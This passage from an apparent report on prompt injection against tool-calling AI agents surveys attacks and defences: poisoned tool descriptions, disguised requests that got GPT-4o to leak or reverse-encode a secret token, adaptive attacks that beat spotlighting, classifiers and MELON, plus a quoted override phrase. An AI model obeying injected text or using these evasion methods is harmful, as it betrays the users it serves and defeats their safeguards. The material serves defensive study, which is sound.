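Small changes to a page mattered just as much. Success rates for five rewrites of the signature page ranged from 0% to 100%, and an attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked. But thirteen new pretexts failed in all 130 trials, although some of the same ideas worked when the researchers put them into the signature page. An attacker therefore gains a lot from obtaining one page that works.

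*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) also found large differences in success rate between wordings of the same demand. On GPT-4o-mini, a plain note succeeded in 25% of cases, and a text that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. With only 20 cases per wording, neither rate differed significantly from the 60% for an authoritative order.

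The pages in these experiments did contain an instruction that a detector could find. A second model, set up to look for exactly these disguised attacks, flagged them in all 80 checks, with no false alarms on clean pages. A general-purpose detector might not do as well. The success rates are also weak evidence about current agents, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other five models were smaller. When the researchers tried four such pages on the ChatGPT product, all 48 valid attempts failed, for reasons they couldn't determine.

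The importer could face this attack through its currency converter. Suppose the converter's input schema has fields for the amount, the two currencies, and the payee's name and account number, the last two "for sanctions screening". Real payment companies do screen payees, so the model has no obvious reason to leave those fields empty. A traditional control works well here. The developer allows the converter to receive only one number and two currency codes, and the application rejects any call that contains anything else, so nobody has to establish whether the stated reason was honest.

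That rule works because a currency conversion needs so little information. An email or a payment reference has to allow free text, and a program that searches free text for secrets is easy to get past. Rahman and Kim built a program that blocked any message containing the token. When the page included an instruction to write the token backwards, GPT-4o did so, and the program missed it every time. An improved version could undo several such encodings, but it missed every message that used a simple letter-substitution cipher the researchers had held back. Restricting where the agent can send data avoids the need to recognize the secret, but it doesn't determine what a permitted recipient should be allowed to have.

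### A false total on a correct invoice

An agent can also take every action the user wanted and still get a value wrong. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and text planted in the invoice tells the agent to report $50. The user receives the requested summary with one wrong number in it. A control that checks which tools the agent used, or in what order, would not detect the error. It would also allow an expected payment call with the wrong account number.

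Chang and colleagues tested this on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no added defence, resisted all 40 original attacks. The researchers then rewrote each attack so that it stayed on the subject of the user's task, applied only under a stated condition, and changed only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Because they made all three changes at once, the test can't show how much the false content contributed.

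*METAPI* compares attacks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Attacks that redirected an action the agent was already going to take, for example by changing the amount of a payment request, generally succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action.

These attacks used an instruction to produce the false value. A supplier doesn't need one, because the supplier writes the invoice and can simply put a higher total on it. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave this case out of their benchmark. They ask who owns each piece of text and what that owner is entitled to decide:

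| Text the agent reads | Within the writer's authority? | Counts as prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| A job applicant's CV claims expertise in AI security | Yes, applicants describe their own qualifications | No |
| The CV tells the agent to hire the applicant | No, the employer decides | Yes |
| The CV states that the personnel department has approved the applicant | No, the applicant can't speak for the department | Yes |
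| A company changes the amount on its own bill | Yes, the company sets the amount | No |
| An unrelated email changes the amount of that bill | No, its sender has no part in the transaction | Yes |

This is a sensible boundary for a benchmark of prompt injection. A false CV or an inflated bill would fool even an agent that separated instructions from data perfectly, so counting either as an injection would misidentify the weakness. But the boundary also means that these benchmarks don't measure how often an agent accepts a lie from someone entitled to supply the fact. If the office manager tells the assistant to pay Keller's invoice, the assistant will normally pay whatever amount is on it.

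A program can check that the invoice's lines add up to the total and that its number doesn't match one the firm has already paid, but a careful liar will pass both checks. If Keller delivered 40 lamps and billed for 60, the invoice could match, character for character, the one Keller would have sent after delivering 60, and no filter, model or human reader could tell the two apart from the text.

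### How firms protect their clerks

People have always been able to deceive clerks in this way. A fraudster might send a bill for goods that never arrived, a letter announcing a new bank account, or an urgent request that appears to come from the director. Firms train staff to be suspicious, but they usually rely on checking the claim against a record that the sender couldn't have written.

For purchases, this is called three-way matching. The buyer's order states what the firm agreed to pay for, the warehouse's receipt states what arrived, and the clerk pays an invoice only if it agrees with both. The same principle covers several of the claims that the importer's assistant might read:

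| Claim in a message | Record to compare it with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You owe 2,400 euros for 60 lamps" | The importer's order and the warehouse's receipt | Someone at the firm colludes, or the warehouse miscounts |
| "We have changed banks" | A call to the phone number already on file | The fraudster controls that phone line |
| "The director has approved this" | The director's own login in the approval system | Someone has stolen the login |
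| "One euro is worth £0.95" | A central bank's published rate | A false rate close to the published one |
| "Our converter is the most reliable" | A trial over several weeks | The company changes the service afterwards |
| "We urgently need this money" | Usually none | The firm has to use its judgment |

An ordinary program can make most of these comparisons, whether a clerk or an assistant prepared the payment. The program has to read the order and the receipt directly from the firm's systems. If it relies on the assistant's account of the order, a forged record in an email could supply both sides of the comparison. The assistant also mustn't be able to edit those records, for the same reason it shouldn't edit the list of bank accounts.

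The assistant needs these controls more than a clerk does, for at least two reasons. A clerk's mail program displays the sender's address in its own part of the window, so an imitation message in the body is visibly part of the body, but the model receives the address and the body in one sequence of tokens. An attacker can also practise privately on a copy of the model, or on a similar one, which a fraudster can't do with the clerk who will open the letter. Dai and colleagues never used GPT-5 while searching for their descriptions, yet on one benchmark it chose their malicious tools 92.1% of the time.

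Business controls also take time, so firms often skip them for small sums. A firm may pay a £30 bill for packing tape without a matching purchase order and accept an occasional loss. An assistant can pay many such bills in a minute, so the firm needs a limit on their daily total as well as on each payment.

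## Do signing, pinning and scanning make tool descriptions safe?

The bookkeeper checks an invoice against records that the supplier couldn't have written. Software developers have comparable checks for code from other companies. They verify who published a package, record exactly which version they approved, download from curated collections, and scan new code for signs of an attack. They can apply all of these to tool descriptions too.

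### What a signature and a hash prove

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a particular text. Suppose the converter company signs its description *d*, producing a signature *s*, and publishes the matching public key *PK*. The lamp importer's client then accepts the description only if

Verify(*PK*, *d*, *s*) = true.

If someone alters a tool description on its way to the client, or breaks into the server and changes it without getting the signing key, the signature check will fail. But the company that holds the key can sign any description, including a malicious one.

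A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice two different texts never share one. To pin a description, the client stores the hash of the text *d*₀ that the developer approved, and accepts a later text *d* only if

H(*d*) = H(*d*₀).

A match proves that the text is the same as the approved text, whoever sent it. A valid signature proves the same thing if the importer's developer, rather than the company, signs that text.

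Both tests are fixed rules that don't depend on what the text means. Clever wording therefore can't get past them, but they also can't detect a lie.

The pin has to cover everything from the server that reaches the model, including parameter names, which Huang and colleagues used to carry an attack. It also has to cover the whole list of tools, because a new tool's description can change how the agent uses the existing ones. And the client needs a reliable way to identify the server, such as its address. Model Context Protocol warns that the name a server gives itself may not be unique.

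### A converter that changes after approval

Suppose the importer's developer approved the converter in June, when its description was honest. In September, an attacker takes over the company's server and adds a sentence telling agents to send all payments through a clearing account. With a pin, the attack fails:

1. The client's copy of the tool list expires, so the client requests the list again.
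2. The server returns the altered description.
3. The client finds that the hash doesn't match and keeps the new text out of the context window.
4. The client shows the developer both versions, with the added sentence marked.
5. The developer sees payment instructions in a currency converter's description and removes the tool.

A signature from the company would have stopped this attack only if the attacker couldn't access the signing key. If the company itself had added the sentence, the signature would have been valid, but the pin would still have detected the change.

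The assistant can keep working while the developer decides, because the client can keep giving the model the approved description. But if the company has changed the tool itself, for example by requiring a date with each conversion, calls will return errors until the developer approves the new version.

### What MCP requires of clients

Clients have to add pinning themselves. The list of changes for the July 2026 revision of the specification includes new rules on caching and change notices but no signing or pinning of tool definitions (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

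A server that supports change notices "should" send one when its tool list changes, and only to clients that have subscribed. An attacker who controls the server can withhold the notice. However, each tool list also carries a time limit, after which the client treats its copy as out of date. An example in the caching rules of Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the limit at five minutes. A client that pins descriptions should therefore check the hash whenever it fetches the list, whether or not it has received a notice.

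The specification has a firmer rule about annotations, which are optional labels separate from the description. A server can use them to state that a tool only reads data or that it may delete something. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reason, according to a post by Model Context Protocol (2026), is that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The post also reports that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so in those clients a malicious server becomes trusted as soon as a user installs it.

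This rule doesn't mention the description itself. A broader principle in the March 2025 specification (copy hosted by Glama, 2025) covers "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". But distrusting a description is harder in practice than distrusting an annotation, because a client can ignore an annotation, while the model needs some description to use the tool.

MCP has an annotation for tools that deal with the outside world, which is a looser equivalent of Chrome's label for untrusted tool output. Proposals for more specific labels were still under discussion in March 2026. Like Chrome's label, the annotation and the proposed labels work only if the server that sets them is honest.

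### A converter that was poisoned from the start

Now suppose the sentence about the clearing account was already in the description when the developer first connected the converter. If the developer misses it, the client stores the hash of the poisoned text, and every later check succeeds because the text hasn't changed. The company's signature is also valid. If someone at the company later removed the sentence, the client would detect a mismatch with the stored hash, raise an alert and block the corrected description.

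The importer's safety then depends on the first reading. Payment instructions stand out in a converter's description, but an attacker can be subtler. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) altered the description of a company email tool to say that it automatically includes relevant context about the user and the organization "for verification purposes". A reviewer could easily accept that as a feature. The researchers also found similarly suggestive wording in about a quarter of the 420 tool descriptions they collected from public examples, so such wording is weak evidence of an attack.

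They then tested three defences against poisoned descriptions: signing, fixed rules that blocked openly risky patterns, and a second language model that vetted each description.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| Signing | 47.0% | 91.8% |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 87.1% |
| Vetting by a second model | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| All three | 72.2% | 78.4% |

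Signing made little difference, as expected when the text is poisoned before signing. Vetting helped most, but agents then failed many more of their ordinary tasks. With all three defences, more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers wrote the poisoned descriptions themselves, and they report two different false-alarm rates for the vetting model, 18.8% and 28.2%. With all three defences in place, 15% of the trials with descriptions altered after approval still ended in an unsafe tool call, though a strict signature check should have rejected every altered description.

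### Curated registries

In a curated registry, a curator reviews each tool first and may have more time and skill than the developer who imports it. The registry can also withdraw a tool for all its users once someone discovers an attack. A listing proves only that the curator accepted the tool, so its value depends on what the curator checked.

The importer also has to know that its client receives the same text the curator reviewed. A malicious server could send the curator a harmless description and everyone else a poisoned one. To guard against this, the registry can publish a hash of the reviewed text for the client to check against what the server sends.

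There is little evidence on how well registries work against poisoned descriptions. Jamshidi and colleagues found that a list of approved tools blocked 46.1% of attacks, compared with 41.2% with no added defence. But checking only that each schema was valid blocked 39.5%, slightly less than no added defence, so a gap of a few points may not mean much. The result is also weak evidence about registries whose curators read descriptions carefully.

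### How good are scanners?

Some scanners read tool descriptions and others read the code. Ye and colleagues give mcp-scanner and AI-Infra-Guard as examples of description scanners, and MCPScan and MCPGuard as examples of code scanners. A code scanner misses attacks written in the description, like the one in Invariant Labs' adding tool, and a description scanner misses malicious code.

Scanner developers often report high detection rates, but these rates depend heavily on the test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show this by auditing their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE checks text against fixed patterns and compares it with known examples, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. In an optional step, a language model reviews some doubtful cases.

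They ran CASCADE on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts. The results varied enormously with what they counted as a detection and which texts they included:

| What counts as a detection | Texts | Attacks detected | Harmless texts wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral or refusal | All 5,000 | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| Refusal only | All 5,000 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Refusal only, with the language model's review | All 5,000 | 42.3% | 4.7% |
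| Referral or refusal | 1,255 distinct texts without templates | 85.8% | 21.1% |

The first two rows describe the same run. CASCADE referred 68.5% of the texts to a person and refused only 51, so a firm would get the 94.8% rate only if someone read more than two-thirds of the texts and judged them correctly. The language model reduced referrals to 38.6% of the texts, taking about two and a half seconds per review. It did this by turning referrals into refusals, including 49 of harmless texts.

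The last row differs because of how the researchers built their test data. They made about two-thirds of the 5,000 texts by inserting a shorter text into one of five fixed templates. They used four of the templates only for attacks, and each of these contained suspicious wording. The fifth was neutral and used only for harmless texts. As a result, a rule that checked only for the wording of the four attack templates detected 72.8% of attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's pattern matcher, which has 93 patterns, detected only 61.1% on its own.

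The templates also affected CASCADE. It flagged 21.2% of harmless texts on their own, but only 3.2% of the same texts inside the template. The template raised the share of attacks that CASCADE flagged from 86.0% to 98.0%.

CASCADE didn't run as its documentation described. Its main rule for refusing a text worked only within the first 48 requests, because the program changed its thresholds after a warm-up period. CASCADE refused twelve attacks early on but only referred them to a person when identical texts came up later. Without the language model, all later refusals came from a component meant to find leaked secrets in a tool's output, which the program applied to the start of each input. One of the texts this component refused was a question about resetting a forgotten password.

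Even the results in the last row may not apply to tool descriptions, because many of the texts came from general prompt injection datasets, and the harmless ones included a question about repairing a cracked pipe. The researchers had also tuned CASCADE on the same collection of texts, so it could do worse on new text.

A scanner can also flag far more honest descriptions than poisoned ones, because poisoned ones are rare. Suppose a registry receives 1,000 descriptions, five of them poisoned, and a scanner performs as in the last row. The scanner would flag about four of the poisoned descriptions and 210 honest ones, so the curator would have to read about 50 honest descriptions for each poisoned one.

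Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also reviewed six other defences for MCP and found no common testing standard. Two of the papers gave no false-alarm rate. A third system, MCPShield, wrongly refused between 2.4% and 29.4% of harmless servers, depending on the language model it used. Hasan and colleagues reported a 5.5% rate of tool poisoning, but that figure came from scanning a random sample of 83 servers, so it represents four or five servers, not about 104 of the 1,899 in the study.

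### Checking the description against the code

A reviewer with the tool's source code can check whether the description is true. Invariant Labs' adding tool needs two numbers to produce a sum, and its code wouldn't need the user's SSH key. The sentence about the clearing account is even easier to reject, because a reviewer can't learn how the payment tool works from the converter's code.

Ye and colleagues think this comparison is hard even for experts, particularly when a description exaggerates but contains no command. Their program, TRUSTDESC, avoids the comparison by generating descriptions from code.

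A generated description can also be wrong. For one spreadsheet tool, the language model wrote that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. TRUSTDESC had an agent try this, the tool returned an error, and TRUSTDESC deleted the claim. Trial runs like this one took about 70% of the time needed to generate a description.

Ye and colleagues tested TRUSTDESC on seven published examples of poisoned tools, and none of the planted instructions or misleading praise appeared in the new descriptions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the attackers had planted their text in the original descriptions, which TRUSTDESC discards. Attacks that used misleading names in the code were more successful, at up to 67.4%. But agents choosing evenly between the modified tool and the original would have produced a 50% rate, so the names gave at most a moderate advantage.

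Generated descriptions can also reveal safeguards that the developer forgot to mention. The spreadsheet tool rejects certain unsafe formulas, but its original description omitted this. Agents tried such a formula, got an error, and then wrote it with a tool that had weaker checks. With the generated description, the model could decline the task before calling either tool.

But a description based on code will omit anything the code doesn't contain. If the converter company's staff enforced its £10,000 quotation rule by hand, TRUSTDESC's description would leave the rule out, and the assistant might break it.

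TRUSTDESC also relies on other defences. Ye and colleagues assume that the code does nothing malicious when it runs, and that a separate filter removes any explicit commands embedded in it.

### When the code runs on someone else's machine

Ye and colleagues randomly sampled 20 MCP servers to test and dropped eight because they were remote or required a paid account. The importer's converter is also remote, so nobody outside the company can check its description against the code it runs.

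For a tool that runs on the importer's own computer, the developer can pin the code along with the description, so neither changes without approval. For a remote tool, the pin covers only the description. The company running it could begin recording every conversion, or put instructions for the agent in its results, without changing the description.

A better option is for the importer to combine its own description of the converter with the earlier limit on what the converter receives. A small program between the converter and the model enforces the limit and passes back a single number. The company's wording then never reaches the model, so the company's honesty matters much less.

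The importer's program also has to handle errors. MCP's specification advises clients to pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call and try again, but a malicious server could put an instruction in an error message. The program can replace each message with one that the developer wrote, such as "unknown currency".

The converter could still return a false rate, so the comparison with a central bank's figure remains necessary. This approach takes some work for each tool, which is reasonable for an assistant with four tools but not for one that chooses among hundreds. It also suits a converter better than a web search, whose results the model has to read as free text.

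## Can a filter or a trained model tell an attack from legitimate text?

The lamp importer can replace the converter company's wording with its own, but it can't rewrite every email its assistant reads. It could instead filter out attacks before they reach the model, or choose a model whose developer has trained it to ignore them.

### Lists of forbidden phrases

Many web applications have a deny-list, a filter that rejects any request containing known attack text, such as `OR 1=1`. Attackers can get around it by writing `OR 2>1`, which is also always true, but a SQL injection still has to be valid SQL, which limits the variations.

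A prompt injection can use any wording the model can interpret. If the importer blocks "ignore previous instructions", an attacker can write that the earlier guidance is out of date, write it in German, or describe the diverted payment as a normal accounting step without mentioning instructions. Blocking more phrases also blocks more legitimate mail. For example, a supplier's warning about prompt injection would probably contain several of the blocked phrases.

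Rahman and Kim found that how often GPT-4o leaked a secret token depended on how a web page described it. They took the page that had got the model to leak the token as a "signature", and changed only the field's name and its short justification. The token leaked in all 10 trials when the page called it a signature, in 10 of 40 when the page used a neutral name such as a trace ID, and in none of 20 when the page called it a credential. An attacker could therefore make a leak more likely by avoiding the vocabulary of credentials.

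### Classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. It scores how likely a text is to be an attack, and the application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three such classifiers: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard. Their developers trained BERT, a small language model, on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

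Unlike a deny-list, a classifier can recognize a familiar attack in new words. But it relies on future attacks resembling those in its training data and being recognizable from their text alone. One text that got past Protect AI's detector described a supposed new company policy requiring staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary tracking file. Real office notes look much like this, so a detector strict enough to catch this one would also block many real notes.

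Two other detectors test how a text affects a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably changed its behaviour. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarize the tool results from the first. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from text in those results. Both methods assume that the attacker can't write a text that doesn't trigger the attack during the check.

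### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) introduced spotlighting. In the simplest form, the application puts special symbols before and after an outside document, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between them. In a stronger form called datamarking, the application inserts a special token throughout the document. An attacker who includes the closing symbol in a document can make it appear to end early, but can't remove marks that the application adds afterwards. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

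*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. Google's researchers found that this worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, so the model was less likely to read them as a command. Their explanation suggests that showing the model where the untrusted text was mattered less. Email summaries kept most of their quality, but the researchers expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

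### Training a model to respect the boundary

A developer can also train the model on an instruction hierarchy, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. The developer gives the model examples of conflicts between message roles and trains it to follow the higher-ranking role. The method relies on the model recognizing roles by their labels, but Ye and colleagues found that a passage's wording can have more effect than its label.

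StruQ (short for "structured queries"), which Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed in 2024, comes closer to a parameterised query. The application uses reserved tokens to separate each prompt into an instruction part and a data part, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples that have commands in the data part and correct answers that ignore them. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, uses two answers to each prompt that contains an attack, and trains the model to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the attacker.

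Both methods assume that a model can learn a general rule from the attacks in its training data. With either method, the developer must also decide where tool descriptions belong. If the descriptions are in the developer message, as in OpenAI's harmony format, a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would obey a poisoned description over the user. If the descriptions are in the data part, the assistant would ignore the converter company's legitimate rule about quotations.

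### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test these defences on fixed collections of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences were for prompt injection and two were for jailbreaking.

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed several attack texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best ones to improve the next proposals. In one version, a language model rewrote the best texts. In another, the researchers also retrained the model that wrote the attacks, using the attacks' scores as rewards. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

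Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rates were as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% for Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Every case tested |
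| Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Many of the successful attack texts used familiar methods. One that got past prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, as effective poisoned tool descriptions do. Most of those that got past the trained models imitated a system prompt. To get past MELON, an attacker told any program that was only summarizing the text to ignore the harmful part, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

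The researchers gave the automated attacks a lot of computing power and didn't measure how much effort an attacker needed to beat each defence. The attacks on classifiers also used the classifier's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the importer wouldn't see. However, people in the competition had only limited feedback and still beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all of these, and the automated search succeeded in 69%.

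### Results since then

In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran METAPI's 12-round attacks against several of the same defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. The last column gives the agent's score on ordinary tasks in the simulated apps with no attack present.

| Defence | Attacks succeeded: everyday apps | Attacks succeeded: customer service | Attacks succeeded: command line | Ordinary tasks: everyday apps |
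|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% | 82.5% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% | 80.4% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 73.6% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 65.1% |
| Data Sentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% | 77.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2.1% | 11.8% | Not tested | 22.9% |

Spotlighting roughly halved the attack success rate in two of the three settings, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The resulting rates are well below 95%, but 12 rounds is a short search, so they don't show that spotlighting has become stronger since 2025. Meta SecAlign's low rates are hard to interpret because it runs on a different model, which completed few ordinary tasks and so may have been unable to carry out many attacks. Rahman and Kim tested the original SecAlign on an agent that could do their simpler task, and their disguised requests for the secret token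 succeeded 32.5% of the time.

The measured success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. In METAPI's everyday apps, attacks written by GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 29% of the time because the model often refused to write them, while attacks written by three other models succeeded at least 50% of the time. A low success rate in a test may therefore reflect the attacking model's refusals.

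Nasr and colleagues cite image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful protection only when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against attacks of that kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing, and uses its attacks to train new models.

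The variety of attacks used in training matters as well as their number. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

### What the developers report

For each major model, AI companies publish a system card that includes safety test results. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's figures are in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each percentage is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

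| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

The two cards report different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests must have differed, and the figures for Opus 5 and Astra aren't directly comparable. Within each card, the newer model is clearly more resistant than its predecessor. On a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5.

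OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release in September. It therefore measures resistance to strong existing attacks, and an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better. The difference can be large. Claude Sonnet 5's attack success rate was 5.9% on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to Anthropic's card, but above 20% in METAPI, where the program refined each attack for a particular task.

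OpenAI's internal test gives a more favourable result. The share of indirect injection attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by users to override the system prompt or the developer. But the test uses attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trained Astra against, so the model may do worse against attackers that write differently.

In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read and used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

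Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, and in 2.09% with additional safeguards. VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser, before safeguards, is 31%. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but a sample of this size is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

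### Independent tests

Gray Swan has since published its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A firm that hosts an open model itself may therefore have far less protection than the system cards suggest.

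Gray Swan says it funds these public tests independently and controls the findings. But it also supplies the benchmark in both companies' system cards, so agreement between the tests and the cards isn't confirmation from a separate tester. PromptArmor, another security company, has a benchmark of long office tasks called *FrontierBreach*, which reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor claims this is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with Gray Swan's 2.5%. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits if these models look vulnerable.

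### A small rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can send the importer 100 emails at almost no cost. To keep the total risk from those emails at 1%, the success rate per email would have to be about 0.01%.

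Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that 2025 model at three numbers of attempts, which we can compare with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one keep failing. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that one firm in 100 is hijacked every time and the other 99 never are. Sending a hundred emails to one firm would then work no better than sending one, but an attacker who didn't care which firm was hijacked could email all 100 and hijack the vulnerable one.

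The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can choose attempts that differ from each other. A randomly chosen wording of Rahman and Kim's signature page worked 52% of the time. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would work 89% of the time, but with three different wordings, at least one worked about 96% of the time.

### Ten attacks in a million documents

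Suppose a company runs a detector on a million documents, ten of which contain attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

- True alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, or about ten.
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 = 9,999.9, or about 10,000.

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person spends a minute on each, checking them all takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the company automatically blocks every flagged document, it loses 10,000 legitimate ones to stop ten attacks. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

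At the same rates, a small firm would also see many false alarms for each real attack, though only a few a day. If the importer receives 200 emails a day, about two will be false alarms, which the office manager can check quickly. But at one attack per 100,000 emails, she would see about 1,000 false alarms before the first real one, and by then she might have stopped reading them carefully.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. If the company blocked a document only when both detectors flagged it, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. In practice, classifiers trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes. Under this rule, an attacker would also have to fool only one detector. Blocking a document when either detector flags it makes attacks harder, but it nearly doubles the false alarms if the mistakes are independent.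 Nasr and colleagues still got past combinations of several detectors.

The 99% detection rate was also measured on a particular set of attacks. An attacker can test texts on a copy of the detector until one passes, and the detection rate for that text is then 0%.

### What theory rules out

One way to define the separation of instructions and data is to average the difference between the two outputs in Choi and colleagues' formula for instruction injection, one with the attacker's text *A* in the data and one with it in the instructions:

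separation = average over *A* of difference(LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*), LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)).

Zverev and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). It lets researchers compare models, but a high average doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker looks for the one *A* with the smallest difference. A model can also score low without being vulnerable. If it ignored *A* in both places, it would score zero and be safe from that text, though it wouldn't be very useful.

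A second theoretical argument concerns filters that try to judge what a text would cause. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will finish. Suppose an email tells the assistant to run a certain program and pay the attacker when the program finishes. If the assistant follows the email exactly and has unlimited time, it pays the attacker only if the program finishes. A filter that classified every such email correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such filter can exist. Glukhov and colleagues made a related argument in 2023 about filtering a language model's output by its meaning.

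This proves only that no filter can be right about every possible text. Real agents have limited time and memory, so a filter could in principle simulate the agent and check what it does, although that might be slow. A filter can also refuse any text it can't classify. Perfect detection of computer viruses is undecidable too, but antivirus software still stops many of them. The proof doesn't establish what share of attacks the best achievable filter would miss, which could be half or one in a billion.

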